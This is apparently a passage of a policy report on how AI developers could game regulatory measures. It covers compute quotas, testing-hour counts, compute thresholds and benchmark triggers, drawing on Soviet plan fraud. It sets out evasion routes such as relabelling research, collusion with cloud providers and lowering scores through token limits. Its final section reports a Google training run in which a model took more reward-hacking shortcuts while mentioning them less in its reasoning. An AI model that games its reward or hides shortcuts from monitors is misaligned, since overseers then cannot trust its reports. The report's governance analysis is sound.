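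Another weakness of a limit on loss is that research continues while developers wait. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use the time to find better ways to train. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the result a "software overhang". Unused improvements pile up during the wait, and capability jumps when the limit is lifted.

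Quotas on compute use are meant to slow the research itself. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most ambitious bill of this kind. Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of compute that frontier companies may use for AI research and development. It would also set minimum spending on safety and security and make companies wait before using new models for AI research. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, though he admits that a year earlier he would have worried too much about poor implementation. An OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about the proportional limits.

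*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail how such a quota could work. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each job by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In the paper's example, the share of a company's compute that goes to advancing capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent once the limits apply. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises to 51 percent of the total.

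A regulator can check the total fairly easily against the number of chips, but checking the classification is harder. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses 64,000 for capabilities research and 4,000 for other research, including safety, and a new law requires it to use 10,000 for safety. The company could move 6,000 chips to new safety projects. It could also report the same 10 percent to the regulator by relabeling existing research that sounds like safety, such as training a model to make fewer factual mistakes or to follow instructions more closely.

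This kind of relabelling can be honest, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in some respects. But the company would have reduced mistakes anyway to please its customers, and research on whether a model deceives its developers would get nothing extra. Spending quotas have the same problem, because an AI company already spends heavily on security to protect its trade secrets and could meet part of SB 27's minimum with that money.

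Dean and Larsen try to prevent relabelling with a strict definition. Any work that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. That closes one loophole, but safety research with a commercial benefit would then have to compete with ordinary product research for the limited capabilities allowance, and some of the most useful safety work might lose out.

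They mark seven points at which a company could attack the scheme, five between the chips and the log of jobs and two between the log and the published totals. They worry most about companies misclassifying capabilities work and using compute outside their own count, both of which can happen without outright deception. They also list lying by executives and conspiracies that a company's leaders don't know about. Lifland adds that a company could do its research through another company's publicly available models.

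A company could also meet the limit by growing. If it uses 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for capabilities research and the limit is 15 percent, it can add about 33,000 chips for customers and comply without cutting any research. A company that doubles in size can double its capabilities research and keep the same share. SB 27 would let the government change its limits over time, and lowering the permitted share as companies grew would help.

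To make relabelling riskier, Dean and Larsen would have companies describe perhaps 30 of their non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If a company had mislabelled 10 percent of the compute in that category, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time, but only 45 percent of the time if it had mislabelled 2 percent. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

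Dean and Larsen don't think their basic scheme could withstand the pressure that a real slowdown would create. They estimate that with stronger auditing, the error would be about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research could really be using 21 percent. That is two fifths more than it reported, but still less than a third of the 66 percent in their example. A minimum for safety research looks much harder to enforce than a limit on capabilities research, because non-capabilities research takes only 4 percent of compute in the same example, and an error of 6 points could be larger than the whole category.

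A compute quota could still slow research a good deal even if companies partly evade it, which is the best reply to people who dismiss quotas as easy to game. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of the proposal, estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

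Fixed shares are also crude, since nobody knows in advance how much safety research a company will need. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this may not matter much, using an economic model in which a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares he tested, committing to one before knowing how well the safety research will work does little harm, unless safety work also advances capability. Much of the work that companies would be tempted to relabel as safety research does advance capability, so it falls under this exception.

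In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean judge compute limits about as good as, or slightly better than, rules that delay the use of new models in AI research, and would ideally use both. Lifland also argues that nearly every proposal to slow AI development needs verified figures on compute use, because a company could otherwise break the rules on chips that nobody is watching. If he is right, verified reporting of compute use would be worth having even if legislators never adopted a quota.

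### Counting tests and hours

A regulator could require a minimum number of tests before a company releases a model, or a minimum number of hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. None of the three state laws does this, but the idea is attractive because anyone can count hours from a timesheet. Some rules and proposals already specify how often checks must happen. Illinois requires a yearly audit, and a Massachusetts proposal would require outside evaluations every four months.

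The value of an hour of testing depends on who does it. Suppose a model has one serious flaw. An expert has a 2 percent chance of finding it in any hour, and a novice following a script has a 0.02 percent chance. Experts cost $500 an hour and novices cost $30.

| Testing | Cost | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert hours | $50,000 | 87 percent |
| 1,000 novice hours | $30,000 | 18 percent |
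| 1,000 expert hours | $500,000 | Almost 100 percent |

If the law requires 1,000 hours of testing, the cheapest way to comply is to hire the novices. A company that had been paying for 100 expert hours could switch to 1,000 novice hours, save $20,000 and report ten times as much testing, but its chance of finding the flaw would fall from 87 percent to 18 percent. The rule would have made the model less safe, even though the company reported its hours truthfully.

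The number of tests is even easier to inflate. A developer can turn one question about dangerous chemistry into 500 by changing the names and wording, and a language model can write the variations in minutes. If the AI system handles the first one safely, it will probably handle most of the others safely, so the 500 tests provide little more evidence than one. If a rule instead required testers to find a certain number of flaws, they could fill the quota with trivial ones, and developers would have a reason to leave problems unfixed until the count began.

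Defenders of minimum counts can reply that some companies would otherwise do almost no testing. For a company that had been doing none, even the novices' 18 percent chance of finding the flaw is an improvement. Early hours also help far more than later ones. In the example, the first 100 expert hours give an 87 percent chance of finding the flaw, and the next 900 add only 13 points. A regulator would therefore do better to require 100 hours from people with proven skill than 1,000 hours from anyone. The requirement would then cover skill, which a count of hours does not measure. But the regulator would have to decide who counts as an expert, and companies would have a reason to argue for a generous definition.

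## False reports and collusion

Falsification means reporting a figure that one knows to be wrong. A company that meets a testing quota by using novices is gaming the quota in a milder way, since it still reports its hours truthfully. Regulators can easily confuse the two, because an honest report and a false one can contain the same number.

Suppose a threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer plans a project that would use 1.2 × 10^26, including 0.25 × 10^26 to generate synthetic data. If the developer cuts the project to 0.95 × 10^26 and reports that figure, it is optimising lawfully. If it runs the full project but leaves the synthetic data out of its report because the law doesn't mention it, it is stretching the definition. If the law plainly counts synthetic data and the developer still reports 0.95 × 10^26 for the full project, the report is false.

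California's SB 53 similarly forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In the Soviet Union, fraud was sometimes hard to distinguish from good-faith reporting. One furniture factory valued its output at provisional prices, which were higher than the prices planners later confirmed, and Harrison counts this as fraud.

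### Harrison's two sets of cases

Before the Soviet archives opened, historians learned about false reporting mainly from emigrants and a censored press. Harrison instead used the records of courts and party investigators.

The court cases come from a crackdown under a secret decree of July 1946, which ordered prosecutors to act against *pripiski*. Between October 1946 and June 1947 there were 160 trials, and justice ministries in the Soviet republics sent Moscow summaries of 59 of them. The other cases come from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, who included most managers. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 complaints of plan fraud, and investigators substantiated 88 of them.

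| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average fraud as a share of plan | 25 percent (10 cases) | 22 percent (29 cases) |
| Average loss to the state | 124,000 rubles (29 cases) | 1.7 million rubles (46 cases) |
| Average private gain | 80,000 rubles (20 cases) | 171,000 rubles (11 cases) |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |

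These were large sums when the average monthly wage was between 570 and 1,000 rubles. But the averages of 25 and 22 percent come from few cases, and those cases were probably not typical. Russia's justice ministry listed 121 trials and described only about a quarter of them, presumably the more serious or complicated ones. In the late 1950s the control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year on all subjects and investigated about 1,000, and Harrison doesn't know how it chose them.

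Emigrants, by contrast, described small lies as widespread and large ones as rare. Harrison reconciles their account with the official records through a rough calculation. He borrows a ratio from surveys of scientists, who admitted to minor malpractice 17 times as often as to fabricating data. Suppose the same ratio held for Soviet managers, the authorities recorded a third of major frauds, and 95 of every 100 recorded cases were major. Those 95 cases would represent 285 major frauds and therefore about 4,800 minor ones, of which the authorities recorded five, or about one in a thousand. The exact figure means little, since scientists aren't factory directors, but the calculation shows how the records could contain mostly large frauds even if most frauds were small.

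### Four ways to cover a shortfall

Harrison sorts the party cases by how the manager filled the gap between output and plan, which also determined who could expose him. Harrison leaves 31 cases unclassified because their records contain too little detail.

Five cases involved **hidden reserves**. In one, from 1952, a textile factory near Vladimir met its plan using machines that the planners had not authorised. The factory did produce the cloth, but it could meet its productivity target only by leaving the extra machines out of the calculation, which the law treated as deception. The manager needed no outside help, so the main danger was that an employee would reveal the scheme.

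**Borrowing from the next period** (21 cases). On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it didn't finish the August tanks until 15 September. At the end of September it still had to make 44 percent of that month's quota. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 percent for September, but it didn't finish the work until 15 October.

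Between 15 September and 15 October, the factory produced a full month's quota. It was working at the planned rate but running half a month late, so one bad month forced the director to file a false report every month until he caught up. The total exaggeration never exceeded about half a month's output, or 4 percent of a year's. The scheme began to fail after the minister congratulated the factory on third prize in a national competition and workers who knew the truth grumbled.

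Harrison classes 15 cases as **simple fraud**, in which a manager reported work that had not been done, with no plan to make up the shortfall and no partner to cover for him. He had to hope that the customer was careless or that he himself would move to another job before anyone noticed. In 1949 and 1950, for example, a transport depot reported journeys that its drivers had never made. Harrison also puts the unfinished flats in Cheliabinsk in this group.

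**Joint schemes** (23 cases, nearly all in farming). Here the seller made the buyer a partner. The clearest case comes from Ovruch, a district in Ukraine:

1. On 1 November 1960, western Ukraine was 147,000 tons short of the 607,000 tons of potatoes it owed the industrial east. The Ukrainian government let farms cover the gap with storage certificates, which promised delivery in the spring.
2. On 12 November, district leaders met the farm managers and issued certificates for 2,000 tons. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles.
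3. By spring the potatoes were gone. The contract required a farm that couldn't deliver to buy its potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, so the farms paid 1.4 million rubles.
4. The farms could now show that they had sold 2,000 tons, and the procurement office could show that it had bought and resold them at the planned margin.

The farms lost 720,000 rubles and workers in the east got no potatoes. The buy-back clause made the scheme work. A buyer who received nothing would normally miss its own plan and complain, but this one met its plan because it received nothing. Harrison found no figures for private gain in any of the joint schemes and thinks officials ran them more for their careers than for money.

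### How many people a false report needs

Joint schemes involved more than 12 people on average, while the other types averaged five or fewer. Harrison argues that size mattered for secrecy. A buyer, an accountant and a local official could all back up a director's story, but each additional member might also give it away. If each has a 5 percent chance of talking, a ring of five stays secret 77 percent of the time and a ring of 12 only 54 percent. For the largest ring in the party files, with 76 people, the chance would be 2 percent. During the crackdown of 1946–47, each extra defendant also added about a year to the longest sentence, which was another reason to keep rings small.

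If medium-sized rings were best at hiding, they should be scarce among those caught. Harrison finds fewer caught rings of three to five people than a standard statistical curve would predict, and concludes that rings of this size tended to escape.

The evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. In the party files, 39 cases involved one or two people, 34 involved three to five and 14 involved more, so there is no obvious gap. The trials seem to show a bigger one, with 37 cases in the smallest group, six in the middle and five in the largest. But those numbers add up to 48 trials, not 59, and if the missing 11 belong in the middle group, most of the gap disappears. The curve also fits small whole numbers poorly, however the rings behaved. Harrison has put his coded data for *Soviet Plan Fraud* online, so other researchers could settle the count.

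### "Equal cheating" and the waves of fraud

Western economists used Soviet output figures to estimate how fast the economy was growing, so they needed to know whether false reports distorted their estimates. In 1956 Nove argued that they probably didn't, because managers had no reason to falsify more in one year than in another. This argument became known as the law of equal cheating.

If managers exaggerate output by the same percentage every year, reported growth equals real growth. Suppose real output rises from 100 to 105 and managers add 5 percent in both years. Reported output rises from 105 to 110.25, which is still growth of 5 percent. If managers instead add 8 percent in the second year, reported output reaches 113.4 and growth appears to be 8 percent.

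Harrison's cases are evidence against the premise. The number of cases peaked during the war, in 1952 and, most sharply, in 1960, just before a scandal over invented meat deliveries in Riazan. The methods also changed, from borrowing in nearly all the wartime cases to joint schemes, which dominated the last wave.

The rate of cheating probably varied over time, though with fewer than five cases a year on average, the exact shape of the waves is uncertain. If closer investigation alone explained the years with more cases, the frauds found in those years should have been smaller. Harrison found that each extra case in a year went with an increase of more than 10 percent in the average size of the fraud. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about false reports from agriculture. Harrison suspects that managers copied one another.

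He still thinks Nove's assumption may do little harm over decades. Borrowing moves output from one period to another without adding much to the total, and officials were supposed to correct the figures when they discovered a large fraud. Growth figures for a single year are much less reliable.

A regulator with a fixed threshold has a harder problem than Nove did, because underreporting by a constant proportion still gives the wrong level. If every AI developer left out a third of its operations, the reported growth of training compute would be correct. But a model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations would be reported at 0.93 × 10^26 and would wrongly fall below a threshold of 10^26.

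### What to expect from AI developers

Private companies also falsify their accounts, and they seem to do so more often when pay depends on results. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of more than 3,000 companies. Of the companies that gave senior executives no performance pay, 6.6 percent had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 percent of those that based more than half of senior executives' pay on performance.

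California doesn't require developers to file a compute figure, so a developer could hide a large model there by saying nothing. The predictions below matter more for rules that require developers to report something, such as Europe's requirement that they notify the Commission.

| Soviet method | AI counterpart | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Keeping efficiency gains undisclosed | Secrecy has occurred, lawfully and mostly for competitive reasons |
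| Borrowing from the next period | Moving the date of a training run or release across a reporting deadline | Prediction |
| Simple fraud | Reporting a false figure that outsiders can't check | Prediction; a counting error and a favourable summary have occurred |
| Joint schemes | Agreeing on an account with a cloud provider or customer | Prediction |

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report, McCandlish said that publishing Anthropic's figures hurt the company competitively but that the issue had become too important for silence. An AI company that hides a better training method breaks no law, unlike the textile factory that hid its machines. It would be making a false report only if a law required it to disclose the method and it denied having one.

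Reporting dates are easier to exploit. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July, so a model that staff began using on 16 July would have had to wait for the next report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the date to leave a model out. But a company that reports every three months could delay an internal launch by a few days and gain almost three months before it had to describe the model. As at the tank factory, this only postpones the problem, but three months may be most of the time that an AI model is the best in the world.

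Nobody has shown that a developer falsified a compute figure. Two less serious cases involve Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. The company's February 2026 risk report drew on a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that the company's summary of the survey had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also thought the survey was too small and poorly framed to show much, though it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. The miscount may well have been an honest mistake, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and readers could not have found it from the published summary alone.

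The other case is the August report, whose public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement matched its best estimate, and the company thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. So this was at most mild shading, not falsification, but it shows how much a true summary can leave out.

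Collusion would require a partner that benefits from the same false report. A company that rents chips to a developer knows roughly how many operations the chips performed, so it is well placed to check the developer's report, but it also wants to keep the developer as a customer. Suppose a developer rents enough chips for 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training. The two companies could agree to describe a quarter of the work on the invoice as serving customers, which would leave 0.9 × 10^26, below the threshold. The invoice would hide real computation, unlike the paperwork in Ovruch, which recorded potatoes that didn't exist. The developer would avoid its duties, and the provider would keep the contract at no cost to itself.

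If Harrison's argument about size applies to AI, frauds that involve fewer people should last longer. Concealing a training run means silencing the engineers who run it, the finance staff who pay for it and probably someone at the cloud provider, which is far more than five people. Changing one figure in a report may need only the person who calculates it and an executive who approves it. A regulator should therefore worry more about false totals for known models than about secret models.

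### Can outsiders check the figures?

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports the three state laws' approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That approach depends on someone being able to tell whether the disclosures are true.

Outsiders mostly can't check the training compute that developers report. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and when estimates are as far off as Nesov's, a developer could undercount by a lot without being detected. Anthropic's disclosure is also hard to check because it gave no figures for individual models.

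Financial data doesn't help much in checking whether a developer has hidden a training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million, it would be about 1 percent of that spending, so nobody could tell from the total whether the run took place. More efficient training makes hidden runs even harder to detect. backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a developer could build a powerful model on a smaller, unmonitored cluster.

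People with access to internal records can do much better. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish some commercially sensitive information, such as information about compute and training. Evaluators see such information and publish their conclusions. According to Brinsa, METR used internal data to examine why Anthropic's models were improving faster, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. That supports the company's broader point that its recent progress came mainly from something else, though it doesn't verify the claim that most models were below 10^26.

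Giving outside reviewers more access can also make their assessment of a company less favorable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw examples that the public version left out, which led them to judge Anthropic's monitoring of its models weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But they had seen only the company's internal report, so they couldn't consider anything Anthropic had left out of it.

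Another METR review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. So on two subjects, in less than three weeks, evaluators who saw private evidence were less reassured than they would have been by the public material alone.

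The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is plausible, but a developer with something to hide could give the same reason. Anthropic did let METR say where redactions affected METR's conclusions, and it made no redactions in the October review, although it had the right to block publication.

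### What insiders can reveal

Employees can see the records and the conversations behind them, so they may know why a figure changed.

Soviet leaders praised whistleblowers in principle but rarely protected them. Harrison draws on research by Nicholas Lampert, who found that whistleblowers could expect few rewards and many penalties. Most complained about colleagues or immediate superiors, who could retaliate long before an authority in Moscow acted. Whistleblowers were also vulnerable because almost everyone in a Soviet enterprise had broken some rule. A law of June 1947 made it a crime not to report certain offences, which suggests that people were reluctant to come forward.

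California's SB 53 gives some AI employees much better protection. If an employee is responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a breach of the act or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

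These provisions are poorly suited to compute fraud. The person who knows that a total is false may be an engineer who schedules jobs on the chips or an accountant who checks the cloud provider's invoices, and neither necessarily has a safety role. California's general whistleblower law would protect them if they reasonably believed the company was breaking the law, and New York and Illinois also have general whistleblower laws. But if the company had only chosen a reading of "training" that favored it, an employee might reasonably doubt that it had broken any law, and reporting it would be riskier.

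Many AI employees also have a financial reason not to report, because they own shares in their company and a scandal could cost them far more than the monthly bonus a Soviet management team stood to lose. Still, they can sue an employer that dismisses them or go to work for a competitor. A Soviet worker who exposed his director had no independent court to turn to, and any new job would also be with the state.

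## Benchmark scores as regulatory triggers

Capability triggers are attractive because testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly than counting operations does. Their main weakness is that a developer can get a low score by testing its model badly, and every figure in its report can still be true. To report a low compute figure, by contrast, the developer has to leave operations out of the count, and an auditor with the right records can find them.

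### What a capability trigger consists of

A trigger needs a set of tests, a rule for turning the results into a score, a cut-off, and a consequence for reaching it. The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes one with all four. AI companies would promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record of 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, a model would reach 205 in early 2029.

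The quarter comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The cut-off depends on rougher assumptions:

1. The worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, did about $700 billion in damage.
2. The most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, did about $3 to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.
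3. Danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point rise used to go with a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests.
4. Chernobyl's damage is seven to eight doublings above Binance's, or 34 to 39 points, which puts the cut-off between 203 and 208.

ptd calls the third step heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the answer depends on it. If danger doubled every 10 points, the same reasoning would give a cut-off between 238 and 248, more than two years later. Even 205 may be late. One forecasting model expects AI to outperform top human experts at 210, which is only about four months further on at the recent pace. ptd accepts that the proposal is far too weak and defends it as a precedent that companies might actually agree to.

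The consequence would still be expensive. By Josh You's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Twenty-five percent of that is about $2.5 billion, and the added cost would be that amount minus whatever the company already spends on safety. A company could put off most of that cost by keeping its best model at 204 for another three months, so this notch would be far larger than the one in the state laws.

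Companies already set their own triggers. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes policies in which a company names a dangerous capability in advance and commits to specific security or safety measures if a model acquires it. Google applied such a policy to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to The Decoder, the company's review found that the model might have reached an early-warning threshold for helping people with few resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Google was still evaluating the risk and could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait, but it took precautions anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But Google wrote the policy itself, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a burdensome trigger imposed by someone else.

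### How an index combines many tests

A plain average of test scores would be misleading, because a model that had taken only easy tests would look better than one that had taken hard ones. Statisticians who work on school exams solved this problem long ago, and the ECI uses the same idea. It gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores together. In a simplified version:

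expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the marks. The 0.1 sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and a real index estimates this rate separately for each test.

| Model's capability | Score on an easy test (D = 140) | Score on a hard test (D = 180) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 88 percent | 12 percent |
| 170 | 95 percent | 27 percent |
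| 205 | 99.8 percent | 92 percent |

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index is harder to lower than a single test score. Suppose a developer makes a model with an index of 170 score 12 percent on the hard test instead of 27. If these are the only two tests, a fit that matches their average puts the model at about 163. If there are ten tests of each kind and the developer lowers only that one score, the index falls by about 0.6 of a point. To move the index much, the developer needs a method that lowers many scores at once.

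The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which covers about half a year of progress. If the cut-off were 205, the ranges of several models would probably include it, and a law would have to specify whether those models count as above it. If the law required 95 percent confidence that a model was above 205, a developer would gain by running fewer tests on its model, because fewer tests would widen the range and make that confidence harder to reach.

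*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method that gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A law could use such probabilities by applying its duties once a model was more likely than not to be above the threshold. But the change of method also moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. If a statute had referred to the index, a private research group's statistical improvements would have shifted the legal threshold by about a month's progress.

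### The pressure towards a high score

Developers normally want high scores, and the best-documented gaming of AI tests is aimed at raising them. Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. By 2025 journalists and companies treated its leaderboard as the main public ranking of AI models.

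*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records of about 2 million of its head-to-head contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025 alone, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the first three months of the year, and academic laboratories had none.

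To see how much this helped, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. A 17-point lead means winning only about 52 percent of contests, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Submitting identical copies of a model and keeping the best score raises the result through luck alone, and the gain grows with the number of copies. If chance moves scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points above the model's true level. Meta's versions presumably differed from one another, so choosing the best one could have raised the score more.

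Companies could also train on the kinds of prompts that Arena users write. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on a test built to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little, which is another example of substitution.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after their own model appeared less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. They also credit the organisers, who started the leaderboard as an academic project and may have ended up with unfair rules through a series of small concessions.

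### Scoring low without a false statement

A regulatory trigger gives developers a reason to report low scores instead of high ones, and they can select a low result as easily as a high one. Suppose a model's true score is 206, the cut-off is 205, and repeated tests scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single test has a 31 percent chance of falling below the cut-off, and the chance that at least one of five tests does so is 84 percent. A developer that may choose which result to submit will therefore usually avoid the trigger with a genuine result.

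A more powerful method is to limit test-time compute, which is the computing a model does while it works on a task. Testers usually count it in tokens. A model with a larger allowance can reason for longer, check its work and start again after a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same models with allowances of different sizes. The results in AISI's *More compute, more capability* include these:

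| Test | Change in token limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million to 50 million per task | Task length rises from about 2 hours to about 14 |
| Cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million per task | Task length rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rises by about 25 percent |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to as much as 5 million | Performance rises by about 22 percent |
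| Health questions | Beyond the usual limit | No further gain |

"Task length" here is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80 percent of the time. The compute a model needs grows roughly in line with task length, so a tight compute limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which matter most for a trigger. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have accurately reported that every model failed.

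The effect is large enough to matter for a proposal like ptd's. A rise from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings. At 5 points each, that comes to 14 points, or a year of progress, so a model that should score 210 might score 196 under a token limit. The conversion is rough, because the ECI covers many subjects and the health test shows that extra compute doesn't always help. Still, a developer who wants to lower an index has to lower many scores at once, and a token limit does that.

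A low token limit can have an honest reason, because long tests cost money. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt at each of 78 tasks costs about $1,000 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and $19,500 with a limit of 50 million. A university might well choose the lower limit. A company that spends billions on compute can't plausibly say that the higher limit is too expensive, but it can say that it followed common practice. AISI itself used the 2.5 million limit in earlier research, though it now treats a score as a lower bound if performance was still rising when the tokens ran out.

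Test-time compute also gives a company an excuse if outsiders notice that it advertised a higher score than it reported to the regulator. It can say that the advertised run had a limit of 50 million tokens and the regulatory run had a limit of 2.5 million. Both scores would be real, and the lower one would be improper only if a rule had fixed the limit in advance.

Weak prompting works in much the same way. AISI found that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A tester who gives the model a one-line instruction and no way to run code removes most of that benefit. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't prevent this, because secrecy only stops a developer from training on the answers.

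A developer can also test an early version of a model. Later stages of training can improve a model a lot, as OpenAI's o1 showed, so a company that tested before reinforcement learning was complete could report an accurate score for a version that nobody would ever use. A similar gap is already possible on public leaderboards, since Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version ranked on Chatbot Arena was the one customers could buy.

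The choice of tests leaves even more room for gaming. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite. A developer that could pick its own tasks could therefore assemble a suite of individually reasonable tasks on which its new model looked no better than the old one.

No public case shows a developer lowering a benchmark score to avoid a legal duty, which is unsurprising while hardly any legal duties depend on such scores. Where a trigger uses a general index, developers will also have a commercial reason to keep their scores high, because customers look at the same number. That reason is much weaker for tests of dangerous skills such as weapons design. Few customers choose a chatbot for those skills, so a low score would lose the company few, if any, sales.

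### When the model responds to the measurement

An AI model can change during training in response to a measurement, even if no one at the company intends it. Soviet tractors did not change in response to being counted. The factory director and workers gamed the count, and at least some of them knew they were doing it.

Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more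 common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Judged by the model's reasoning, training seemed to have removed more than half of the problem. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

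*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case is only one small run, but it should worry anyone designing a trigger. If duties depended on how often a model's reasoning mentioned a shortcut, a developer that trained against such mentions would escape those duties and might sincerely believe its model had improved, even though the model took more shortcuts than before.

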